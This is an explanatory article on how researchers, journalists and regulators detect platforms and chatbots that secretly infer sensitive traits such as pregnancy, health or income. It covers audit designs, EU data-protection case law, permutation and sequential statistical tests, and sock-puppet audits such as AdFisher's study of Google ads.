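# How outsiders detect AI systems that secretly infer sensitive traits

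## What is undisclosed inference, and what can an outsider observe?

Undisclosed inference is the practice of working out something about people that they never stated, without telling them. Often the thing inferred is a sensitive trait: a personal characteristic, such as health, religion, politics, sexuality, ethnicity, age or income, whose exposure or use can harm someone. Advertising networks, phone apps, social media platforms and chatbots all hold data from which their operators could draw such conclusions. An operator that does so quietly has little reason to publish the fact, so researchers, journalists, regulators and litigants have had to find ways of detecting it from outside. (In machine learning "inference" also means the running of a trained model. Here it always means a system's conclusion about a person.)

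Some operators announce what they infer. OpenAI, for example, predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the hours at which the user is active and the age the user gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. Users whom the system places under 18 get extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. They also see no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult whose account moves into the teenage category receives an email and can see the category in the account settings. They can also object in writing and, where verification is available, end the predictions by proving their age to an outside company.

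Suppose instead that a chatbot company ran a similar model on the same signals to estimate which users were pregnant, kept the scores and used them to choose offers, but told users only that it "uses data to personalise your experience". Users would get no email and find no entry in their settings, so they could not object to the prediction because they would not know about it. An inference is undisclosed when the operator has not told the affected people about it in terms they could understand, and the company's statement is too vague to do that. Disclosure can also be partial. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of age prediction gives an error rate, so an outsider still has to test the system to learn how often it mistakes a forty-year-old for a teenager.

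### Three forms of inference

In its plainest form, an inference is stored as an explicit label. The user's database row holds an entry such as "female, 0.93", where 0.93 is the system's estimate of the probability that the label is correct. A company can sell such an entry, a court can order the company to produce it, and the person it describes can ask for a copy.

A model can also represent a trait without labeling it. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, learns to predict text, and it converts a conversation into long lists of numbers to predict each new word. Those numbers may differ systematically between older and younger users because the difference helps with prediction, even though the model has no field called "age". *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which complex models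 formed implicit hypotheses about their users, which led to different treatment for people with the same goal. Finding such a representation directly requires a white-box test, which reads or alters a model's internal workings, and operators of commercial systems seldom have to allow one.

The remaining possibility is a proxy, a feature that correlates with a trait and can stand in for it. A lender that sets its terms by postcode may treat poorer applicants worse even though no part of its system represents income. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argued that someone who obtained a platform's code would not find a line ordering discrimination against users who are not white. They suggested that the discrimination may lie in the combination of the algorithm and its data, in which case someone who reads only the algorithm will miss it.

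Strictly speaking, a system that relies on a proxy for a sensitive trait has not inferred the trait. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant who gets worse terms, but it is important to an investigator who wants to publish the sentence "this company infers its customers' income", because that sentence may be false even where the harm is real. Telling inference apart from reliance on a proxy is a main difficulty in designing experiments on hidden systems.

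### Five claims, and the evidence for each

An accusation of undisclosed inference contains five separate claims:

1. The operator collected data that bear on the trait.
2. Its system inferred the trait from them.
3. It stored the result.
4. It used the result.
5. It did not tell the people concerned.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A photo-backup service may hold a picture of a pregnancy scan and never analyse it. A system may compute a trait when choosing an ad and discard it a second later, or a label may stay in a database long after the company abandoned the project that produced it. The fifth claim, that users were not told, can be false even when the other four are true. ChatGPT's age prediction, for example, involves collection, inference, a stored category and use, and OpenAI tells its users about it. To establish the fifth claim, an investigator has to search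 the operator's policies, settings and notices, and then argue that an ordinary reader would not have understood from them what the system was doing.

Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence to work with, and most of them bear on only one or two of the claims.

| What the outsider observes | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: answers, rankings, prices | Use: treatment changes when a trait, or a sign of it, changes | Whether the system represents the trait or relies on a proxy; whether it stores anything |
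| Ads | Use, in the choice of who sees what | Whether the advertiser, the platform or a data seller drew the conclusion |
| Network traffic | Collection: which data left the device, and for which company | Everything that happens on the company's servers |
| Code on the device | Collection, and inference if the model runs on the device | Whether the code ran for a given person; what the servers do |
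| Stored records | Storage | Whether the records are complete; whether anyone used them |
| Compelled documents | Potentially any of the first four claims | Whatever the order did not cover |

Outsiders mostly get stored records through access requests, in which a person makes a legal demand for the data an organisation holds about them. They get compelled documents from regulators' investigations and from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents, data and testimony.

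The usual obstacle to observing inference is that outsiders can't see what happens on the company's server. App stores have the same problem. Google and Apple review apps and require developers to declare what data each app collects and shares. But as Radway and colleagues point out, neither can verify what a developer does with data after it leaves the phone, so both rely on what the developer declares.

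In a black-box test, an auditor changes a system's inputs and observes its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least this much access to any AI system, because query results are definitive evidence about the system itself, while other kinds of access yield less conclusive evidence. They also concede that a black-box audit cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not supply the evidence a legal claim requires. These limits matter a great deal for undisclosed inference. An auditor of discrimination can stop after showing unequal treatment, since that is the complaint, but someone who alleges a hidden inference is making a claim about the system's internal workings, for which outputs are indirect evidence.

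Cen and Alur discuss access that the law or the operator grants. Many of the people who look for hidden inference are third-party auditors in Cen and Alur's sense, who neither belong to the audited organisation nor work for it under contract. This group includes regulators, who often have legal powers, but also journalists, non-profits and academics, who often have only an ordinary user's access, which the operator can limit or withdraw.

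### Where the vocabulary of audits comes from

The word "audit" came to this field from housing. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers applied the method to hiring by sending employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and comparing the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in the same way, and their classification of five audit designs gave the field much of its vocabulary. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of algorithm audits, cites their work for its treatment of methods.

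In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. The airline industry offers a precedent. After American Airlines rigged its SABRE reservation system to favour its own flights, US regulators in 1984 required the operators of such systems to give their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would work for modern platforms, because the platforms guard their code as a trade secret and it is too complicated to interpret by reading. Even after the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did.

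In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what a platform showed them or share their records of it. The audit does not disturb the platform, but it reveals little about causes because the researcher manipulates nothing. It also fails where it would be most useful here, since people are reluctant to discuss their health or finances. Their answers are unreliable as well. Survey researchers who compared what people reported with what they had done found error rates as high as 50 per cent on questions that carry social pressure.

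A scraping audit sends repeated automated queries to a platform, again without random assignment. A sock puppet audit does use random assignment. Researchers write programs that impersonate users, typically through accounts under invented identities, and vary one characteristic at a time. These can include characteristics that real volunteers might not want to reveal, such as HIV status or poverty. The method involves deception, puts false data in the platform's systems and, in the view of Sandvig and colleagues in 2014, carries a serious risk of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. They therefore preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans do what the sock puppets would have done. The law apparently might allow people to do this while forbidding a program from doing the same, a distinction they found absurd.

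This classification was built to detect discrimination, and it covers hidden inference unevenly. Four of the five designs record what a platform shows to people, which is evidence of use. None involves intercepting the data a phone sends, taking apart an app or demanding one's own file, the methods that give the most direct evidence of collection and storage.

### Inferred data in European law

In the European Union, it mostly makes no legal difference whether a company was told a trait or guessed it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives certain traits special protection. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, or data that concern health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless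 an exception such as explicit consent applies. It also covers genetic data and biometric identification. Age and income are not on the list, so a secret estimate of someone's salary falls outside Article 9.

The leading decision on indirect disclosure is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. No declaration stated anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" some traits and data "concerning" others, including sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction. It noted that the GDPR defines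 data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. Data therefore count as sensitive if someone can work out a sensitive trait from them by deduction or cross-referencing.

The case concerned publication by a public authority rather than a company's undisclosed profiling of its customers, but later rulings are closer to that situation. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* groups the decision with two others, on Meta in 2023 and on the pharmacy Lindenapotheke in 2024. Under this case law, according to HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This makes the investigator's task easier, because proof that a company collects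 data of a kind that reveals health or religion may carry legal weight by itself, without proof that any model drew the conclusion.

The EU is now revising the GDPR. Newman (2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*) reported that the European Commission removed a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data before it published its proposals. Member-state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. One contested proposal would widen the exceptions that let companies process special-category data to develop and operate AI systems. Latvia warned the Council of the EU that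 an exception for a single technology could fragment the law.

### How cheap inference has become

Inferring sensitive traits from personal data once took a large store of structured records, such as purchases and browsing histories. Radway and colleagues have shown that a phone app can now do it with much less. They built Priva-See, which asks for access to photos, calendar, contacts and location (and reminders on iPhones) and passes the contents to language models with instructions to infer details such as politics, diagnoses and relationships. They paid 465 adults in the United States 15 dollars each to install it on their own phones.

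The models were openly available, had no special training, and ran on eight graphics processors. The app collected only ten photos from each phone, chosen by simple rules that gave priority to screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private". For location data, it used only the phone's current position. It returned five inferences in an average of 2.73 minutes.

Participants rated 48.8 per cent of the inferences accurate, 16.7 per cent somewhat accurate and 17.8 per cent extremely inaccurate. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5 per cent of the inferences, religion for 4.5, politics for 2.4 and sexual orientation for 1.4. One participant confirmed the model's inference about which drug they were taking for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In another case, the model inferred probable membership of the Mormon church from an organisation's name in the contact list.

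The 48.8 per cent accuracy figure covers only the five inferences that a second stage of the system picked out because they seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants judged the accuracy themselves, and some of the statements would fit a great many people, such as one about a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Radway and colleagues compare the figure with the 24.4 per cent that an earlier study found for major data brokers, but that study measured something different, the accuracy of age and gender brackets. Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the recorded inaccuracies. In the researchers' example, the system assumes that a person is rich because the neighbourhood is, again using postcode as a proxy. Some of these errors may reflect the sample, in which 28.7 per cent of people earned under 25,000 dollars a year. Radway and colleagues expect a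 large company, with more data and computing power, to do better than their prototype, which is plausible, though they did not measure it.

Priva-See's designers modelled it on their best understanding of how advertising companies would use language models, but they did not observe any company doing so, so it demonstrates only what is possible. It also shows how little evidence such a system can leave. The app sent its data over an encrypted connection, the models ran on a remote server, and the researchers deleted the raw data and the inferences afterwards. If a company worked the same way, an investigator watching the phone would see an upload much like a photo backup, and an access request a week later might turn up no label. The investigator would then have to look for ads, prices or answers that change with the trait.

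## How can an experiment show that a hidden system responds to a trait?

Suppose an investigator suspects the chatbot company from the earlier example, which secretly scored its users for pregnancy. The investigator opens two accounts and mentions morning sickness in one. An hour later, that account receives an offer for prams and the other does not. With only two accounts, the investigator cannot tell whether the company's system reacted to the remark or was showing pram offers to a random tenth of all users that afternoon.

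In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues worked out what evidence would show that a hidden system responds to a trait. They studied how Google used data about web visitors to choose ads. They came from information flow analysis, the branch of computer security that asks whether secret inputs to a program can affect what an untrusted person sees. Its usual methods require the program's code, or at least the ability to run and reset the program at will. They showed that without either, detecting a flow of information becomes a problem of causal inference, as in a drug trial.

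### Noninterference

The property under test is called noninterference. Divide everything that goes into the system into the trait signal, *h*, and all other inputs, *l*. Let Q(*h*, *l*) be the probability distribution over the outputs that the investigator can see. The system has noninterference if

Q(*h*₁, *l*) = Q(*h*₂, *l*) for every *h*₁, *h*₂ and *l*.

A system has interference if any change to the trait signal, with everything else kept the same, alters the probability of any visible output. The definition compares probabilities rather than single outputs because ad auctions and chatbots are partly random, so the same question asked twice can get different answers.

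A tester could find interference by running the system with one signal, resetting it to its starting state and running it again with the other. Outsiders can't reset Google, whose state changes during the first run, and advertisers keep changing their bids. Tschantz and colleagues proved that in this situation no black-box method can be certain whether there is interference. Suppose a method examines a record of inputs and outputs and reports interference. A second system could exist that would have produced the same outputs regardless of the inputs. Given the same record, the method would again report interference, this time wrongly. A similar argument rules out certainty about noninterference.

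The same mouse cannot both receive a drug and go without it, so medical researchers divide many mice into groups at random and compare the groups. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system has interference if and only if the trait signal has a causal effect on the visible outputs while the other inputs are held fixed. The same experimental design can therefore test for interference, with accounts in place of mice, the trait signal in place of the drug, and the ads or answers as the response.

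Random assignment matters because accounts differ in ways the investigator cannot see. For instance, the platform may have put some of them into a trial of a new feature. If a random draw decides which accounts get the signal, those accounts are as likely to land in one group as in the other. After the draw, the groups must differ only in the signal, and it is easy to introduce other differences by mistake. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five language models, asking them to judge job, loan and emergency-care cases that differed only in the person's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to fall 0.32 points behind on a five-point scale because the two groups had different applications. On the same applications, the gap was about 0.01.

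An experiment on a live platform also cannot separate the platform's behavior from that of the companies around it. If Google passed a signal to an advertiser and the advertiser then raised its bid, the ads would change even if Google's own software did not use the signal.

### A permutation test, step by step

An investigator could open ten new accounts with the chatbot company and randomly pick five to mention a pregnancy in conversation. The other five have a conversation of the same length about a holiday. Each account then loads fifty offers, and the investigator counts those for baby products. If the pregnancy accounts get 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and the holiday accounts get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a permutation test calculates how often the random draw alone would have put the five highest counts in the pregnancy group.

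1. Choose a measure of difference, before looking at the data. Here it is the average of the pregnancy accounts minus the average of the holiday accounts, which comes to 8 − 3 = 5.
2. Assume that the signal had no effect. This assumption is the null hypothesis. If it is true, each account would have received the same count whichever conversation it had, so the labels "pregnancy" and "holiday" are arbitrary.
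3. List every way of giving five of the ten accounts the pregnancy label. There are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.
4. Recompute the difference for each of these groupings.
5. Count the groupings whose difference is at least as large as the real one.

Only the real grouping gives a difference of 5. The next-largest difference, 4.6, comes from swapping the account that got 6 with the account that got 5. The p-value is the share of groupings at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 1/252, or about 0.004. This test is one-sided because it counts only differences in the direction the investigator predicted. An investigator who would have reported fewer baby offers as a finding too must also count the mirror-image grouping, which gives 2/252, or about 0.008.

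The result weakens gradually as the two groups' offer counts overlap more. If the lowest pregnancy account had received 5 offers and the highest holiday account 6, two groupings would have been at least as extreme as the observed one, and the one-sided p-value would again have been about 0.008.

A p-value of 0.004 means that if the signal had no effect, the draw would produce a split this clean once in 252 experiments. It does not mean that the company has a 0.4 per cent chance of being innocent. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 or 0.01. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption: whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof, and the threshold determines how often researchers will wrongly accuse a system.

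The number of accounts limits how strong the evidence can be. Six accounts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even results that separate the groups perfectly give a p-value of 0.05. Tschantz and colleagues pointed out that an earlier method for studying Google's ads used three browsers, so its p-value could never fall below about 0.17.

Tschantz and colleagues also ran the test, with ten browsers at a time. Five visited websites about cars while five sat idle, and then all ten collected ads from the *Times of India* site. In 18 of 20 runs, a count of the ads containing car-related words gave a p-value below 0.05, and in most runs it was the lowest possible value, 1/252. A cruder measure, which recorded only whether a browser had seen any such ad, found no significant difference in any of the 20 runs, even though it used the same data. The researchers therefore advise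 running a pilot study to find a sensitive measure, then collecting new data for the test itself.

### Ways to go wrong

Accounts with identical histories often get different search results. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, traced such differences to updates of the search index, inconsistencies between data centres and the search companies' own trials. They therefore duplicated one account in every experiment. To test gender, they created accounts marked male, female and other, plus a second female account. Any difference between the two female accounts was noise, so only a larger difference between accounts of different genders could count as personalisation.

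The noise can be very large for chatbots. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were rerun on commercial chat systems, the sets of recommended brands overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 means identical sets. Sets from prompts written for different kinds of customer overlapped by 0.22 to 0.35. A tester who ignored the noise would attribute all of the difference between these sets to the customer's traits, when roughly half or more of it is noise.

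An investigator can also check an analysis by running the whole experiment on two identical groups. With a 5 per cent threshold, the analysis should raise a false alarm in about one run in twenty. Tschantz and colleagues ran this check twenty times, using ten idle browsers each time. Over the twenty runs, each of their permutation tests produced one false alarm, while the chi-squared test, a standard test for comparing proportions, produced twelve.

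The chi-squared test failed because it treated each of the nearly 500 ads in a run as an independent observation, when the run had only ten browsers. Ads shown to the same browser resemble each other. In another experiment, the researchers saw a browser receive one kind of ad for a time and then switch to a different kind. Someone testing a chatbot would make the same mistake by holding fifty conversations from each of ten accounts and reporting 500 results. The fifty conversations from an account aren't independent if the chatbot remembers its users or the company assigns accounts to different versions of the product. The tester can avoid the mistake by reducing each account's results to a single number, such as their average, and shuffling the labels of accounts. Extra conversations make that number more precise, but the sample is still ten accounts.

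Accounts also influence one another. Tschantz and colleagues compared a browser that collected ads alone with one that ran beside seven others. In one experiment, the solitary browsers received 37 different ads and the accompanied ones 25, and three repetitions also found fewer different ads for the accompanied browsers. Browsers that draw on the same advertisers' budgets can hardly be independent, which many standard tests require them to be. The permutation test does not, because if the signal had no effect, the labels are arbitrary however much the accounts affect each other. The accounts should still run at the same time, because ads change from hour to hour. If a computer cannot run them all at once, it can run them in batches and shuffle labels only within each batch, as Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) did with AdFisher in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*.

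Earlier queries can contaminate later ones. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from an address in Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and the second set of results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect vanished after ten minutes, so they left eleven between searches. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) reports the same effect years later: after a search for train tickets to Manchester, a search for pizza places returned a Manchester result, even in a private browsing window. That study ran too many queries to wait ten minutes between them. If a chatbot has long-term memory, no pause may be long enough, so using a new account for each condition is safer.

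Finally, an investigator who tests enough traits will find an apparent effect by chance. Across twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, even if the system responds to none of the traits. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty traits the threshold is 0.0025, so the perfect split in the worked example, with a p-value of 0.004, is no longer significant. With five accounts per group, a perfect split is significant only if the investigator tests at most twelve traits. Six per group lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/924, or about 0.001, which is low enough for twenty traits.

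Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 comparisons they had planned in advance, and none was significant after correction. One of these was a 0.047-point advantage for Black names in hiring, on a five-point scale, which would have counted as significant had it been the only test. The advantage may be real, since it appeared in four of the five models and an earlier study had found one about twice as large. Correction protects against false accusations but misses some small effects.

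### Inferences that never change an output

If the chatbot company computes its pregnancy scores but only stores them in a database, every user gets the same offers and answers they would have got anyway. Noninterference then holds for everything the investigator can see, so the investigator can't detect the inference, however many accounts they use. The same is true if the company sells the scores to a buyer whose dealings with users the investigator never observes. Only other evidence, such as the stored records, could reveal the inference.

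How much falls under this limit depends on what the auditor can see. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for auditing decision-making models, describes one model whose decisions passed even though the probabilities behind them leaned towards some groups. An auditor would catch the leaning only with access to those probabilities.

A test can also miss an inference that does change outputs, for example by ending too soon. Tschantz and colleagues set one browser to repeatedly visit the hundred websites most popular with women, and another the hundred most popular with men. Google's settings page, which shows users part of their ad profile, listed no gender for either until about thirty hours had passed, so a one-day test would have found no inference. The measure of difference may also fail to register the change. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language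 Models* (2025) applies the permutation test to chatbot-style text by scoring how similar the responses are in meaning, and cautions that a result of "no difference" covers only what the score can detect. To prove noninterference, an investigator would have to try every possible sequence of inputs and every possible measure of the outputs.

Researchers can, however, show how large an effect the experiment would have caught. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a method for measuring how remembered facts about users alter a language model's reasoning, does this with two kinds of comparison. One adds meaningless details such as stray punctuation, which should change nothing, and the other adds major life events, which should change a lot. If the life events make no difference, the measure is too weak to be worth using on subtler traits.

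Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their data. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four candidates. That limit is below the largest ranking penalty reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, 0.067 places. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for loans or emergency care. When a null result includes such a limit, a regulator can conclude that any effect of the tested signal on the tested output is smaller than the limit.

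### Responses that come from a proxy

If the pregnancy experiment succeeds and other investigators replicate it, they will have shown that mentioning a pregnancy changes the offers, but not that the system concluded the user was pregnant. A program that matches words in a conversation to words in a catalogue, and represents nothing about the user, would produce the same ten counts and the same p-value, because the test detects only whether the output depends on the signal.

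Every signal of a trait also conveys other information. Investigators often simulate an interest by sending a browser to websites about it, but those pages cover other topics too, a problem Datta and colleagues call "profile contamination". Names suggest social class as well as race, as Vohra and Ravikiran concede about their own design. No single experiment can settle whether a system responds to the trait or to something else the signal conveys, but further experiments can narrow the possibilities if the rival explanations predict different results.

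An experimenter can keep the key words the same and change whom they describe. Half the test accounts write "I have terrible morning sickness" and half write "my sister has terrible morning sickness". A system that only matches words should show both groups the same offers. If offers for baby products go mainly to the first group, the system is distinguishing the user from the sister, which is much closer than word-matching to inferring that the user is pregnant.

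If the suspected proxy is a separate feature from the trait, the investigator can vary the two independently. For example, to test whether a lender infers income or only reacts to postcode, the investigator could use four groups of accounts that combine a rich or poor postcode with other signs of high or low income. If the loan terms depend only on postcode, the lender's system is relying on the proxy. If the terms vary with the other signs within a single postcode, postcode cannot be the explanation, although one of the other signs might also be a proxy.

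It therefore helps to use several signs of the trait that have little else in common. A question about folic acid, a calendar entry for an antenatal class and a query about wearing a seat belt over a growing bump share almost no words. If all three change the offers in the same way, a single estimate of pregnancy explains this more simply than a separate proxy for each. The evidence for a single estimate is stronger if the change extends to outputs with no obvious link to the words, such as life insurance. A placebo group should mention an irrelevant personal detail, such as a hobby, because a chatbot may change its answers whenever a user mentions anything personal.

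Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's visible traits from that of the user's behaviour. In most sock puppet studies, an account that poses as an older person usually has both an older profile and older tastes, so researchers can't tell which of them changed the feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on the social network X. Eighty accounts shared each of fourteen written personas, which determined what the agent liked and whom it followed. Within a persona, only the age, gender or location visible to X varied. These signals made little difference on average across all personas. However, individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and these ran in different directions, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed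 them.

This design isolates the response to traits the platform can already see. Detecting undisclosed inference also requires accounts with identical or blank profiles but different behaviour. If behaving like an older user shifts the feed in the same way as declaring an older age, the platform is probably treating the behaviour as a sign of age.

Even a full set of such experiments can't rule out that the system uses an elaborate collection of proxies instead of inferring the trait. But at that point the difference matters little. Suppose a system reacts the same way to every sign that a user is pregnant, across many kinds of output, and stops reacting when the pregnant person turns out to be the user's sister. That system is in effect inferring pregnancy, even if its engineers describe it differently.

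### Stopping when the evidence suffices

An ordinary permutation test requires the investigator to fix the number of accounts in advance, and if the effect is large, most of them are unnecessary. Checking the p-value after each new batch and stopping once it falls below 0.05 can reduce the number of accounts, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

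Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this penalty. One family of them treats evidence as winnings from a bet, and Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) set out its mechanics in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets part of it on each new observation:

W*ₜ* = W*ₜ*₋₁ × (1 + λ*ₜ*Z*ₜ*)

Here W*ₜ* is the wealth after observation number *t*, Z*ₜ* is the observation, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ*ₜ* is the stake, which the auditor must choose before seeing Z*ₜ*. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the wealth does not grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. At the 5 per cent level, the auditor can stop and report an effect as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

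To apply this to the chatbot, the auditor creates accounts in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which of the two mentions a pregnancy. Z is +1 if the account that mentions it gets more baby offers than its partner, −1 if it gets fewer and 0 for a tie. With a constant stake of one half, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight straight wins bring it to 25.6, past the threshold. If one pair is a loss, the auditor needs eleven pairs in all.

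With a fixed sample size, five straight wins would have been enough, since their p-value is 1/32. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires stronger evidence. This is worthwhile when the auditor does not know the size of the effect beforehand and would otherwise have to choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect worth finding.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured the saving in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. They trained models to predict from US census data who earns over $50,000, then audited them for unequal treatment of men and women. Their test, a relative of the betting method, could end in a finding of violation (a gap of more than five percentage points), a finding of compliance, or no verdict if the queries ran out. They ran each audit twenty times.

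| Actual gap | Average queries, sequential test | Correct verdicts, sequential test | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 4,000 queries, 100% correct |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 queries, 100% correct |
| 7.5 points* | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 queries, 100% correct |

*Measured only among people who did earn over 50,000 dollars.

For the large gap, the sequential test saved 95 per cent of the queries. As the gap approached the five-point tolerance, the saving shrank and verdicts became rare, although in these three cases every failure was an inconclusive run rather than a wrong answer. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact limit on false alarms, because they borrowed their stopping thresholds from a simpler test, but the betting method does guarantee such a limit.

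Tests on language-model services follow the same pattern. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect services that secretly answer some queries with a different model from the one they advertise. The test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and after 68 when it was a distinct model. When only a randomness setting changed, the test almost never produced a result within the 200-query limit.

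Sequential tests can also cover many traits at once. The Bonferroni version multiplies the threshold of 20 by the number of traits, so with twenty traits the wealth on one of them must reach 400. Bharti and colleagues show that combining the evidence can be much faster when the system responds to many traits. If the streams of data are independent, the auditor can multiply the twenty wealths together and compare the product with 20. For example, eight wealths of 1.5 and twelve of 1 give a product of about 26, which is enough. This result shows only that the system responds to at least one of the twenty traits, so the auditor has to test them separately to learn which.

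## What have investigators learned from fake accounts?

The simplest experiment of this kind is a sock-puppet audit, in which investigators set up accounts for invented people. Audits of Google, TikTok, WeChat and ChatGPT have found systems whose behaviour changes with what an account reads, watches or sends. They have much more rarely shown that a system inferred something about the person behind the account.

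### Building the accounts

Fake accounts first have to pass as ordinary users. Researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake so that the platform behaves as it normally would, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers disguised their accounts by routing them through residential internet addresses in the United States, matching each account's language and time zone to its address, and checking that the browser did not leak its true location.

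Each account then needs a history, since a new account gives the platform little information about its user. A program can build that history on the web by visiting a list of sites, but on TikTok it has to react to videos one at a time. In the audit of personalisation drift, a language model received information about each video, such as its description and transcript, along with the account's assigned topic and stance, and predicted how such a user would respond.

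Choosing the signal is difficult because a fake account has no real income or pregnancy, so investigators have to vary something that stands in for the trait. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of ads on TikTok, used the price of the user's device as a stand-in for income. Expensive and cheap phones may also differ in brand and operating system, which makes the effect of price harder to isolate. The audit also duplicated every account to measure random variation.

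The remaining steps are to record what each account sees and to compare the groups, for example with a permutation test.

### Google's ads and its settings page

AdFisher, the tool Datta and colleagues built to study Google's ads, is the founding case for this subject because it recorded both the ads and what Google told users about their advertising profiles. Google's Ad Settings page listed the interests and demographic traits the company had inferred from a user's browsing, and users could edit the list.

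In the most relevant experiment, one group of automated browsers visited websites about substance abuse while a control group waited. Both groups then collected ads from a news site. AdFisher used part of the data to train a program called a classifier to identify a browser's group from its ads alone, so the researchers did not have to guess which ads would differ. It then tested the classifier on data not used in training. The classifier could separate the groups because only the browsers that had visited the substance-abuse sites received ads for Watershed Rehab. The researchers found no differences between the two groups' settings pages.

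Datta and colleagues use the term "opacity" for cases where browsing changes the ads but not the settings page. Wills and Tatar had noticed this earlier, but they worked mostly by hand, on a small scale and without statistics. The experiment by Datta and colleagues bears on what Google disclosed as well as what it used, because Google presented the page as an account of what it had inferred, and the page omitted something that was affecting the ads.

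The experiment does not show that Google inferred an addiction. A rehabilitation company could have paid to reach people who had recently visited its website, which requires a record of the visit but no inference about the visitor. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible, and they did not claim that Google had clearly violated its privacy policy. The control browsers had visited no websites, so the difference might have come from browsing in general, although that would be unlikely to produce ads for rehab.

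In another AdFisher experiment, the researchers set the gender on the settings page to male for some browsers and female for others, then sent both groups to websites about employment. The simulated men more often saw ads from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. The result is evidence of unequal treatment based on a stated trait, but it does not show whether Google could infer a user's gender without being told.

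The settings page had some effect. Two groups of browsers visited a dating site, and one group then deleted dating from its listed interests. Dating ads remained among the top ads only for the group that kept the interest. If anything, this makes the omission of substance abuse more misleading, because a user who deleted an interest and saw the ads change would have good reason to believe the page was complete.

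### Feeds that follow what a user watches

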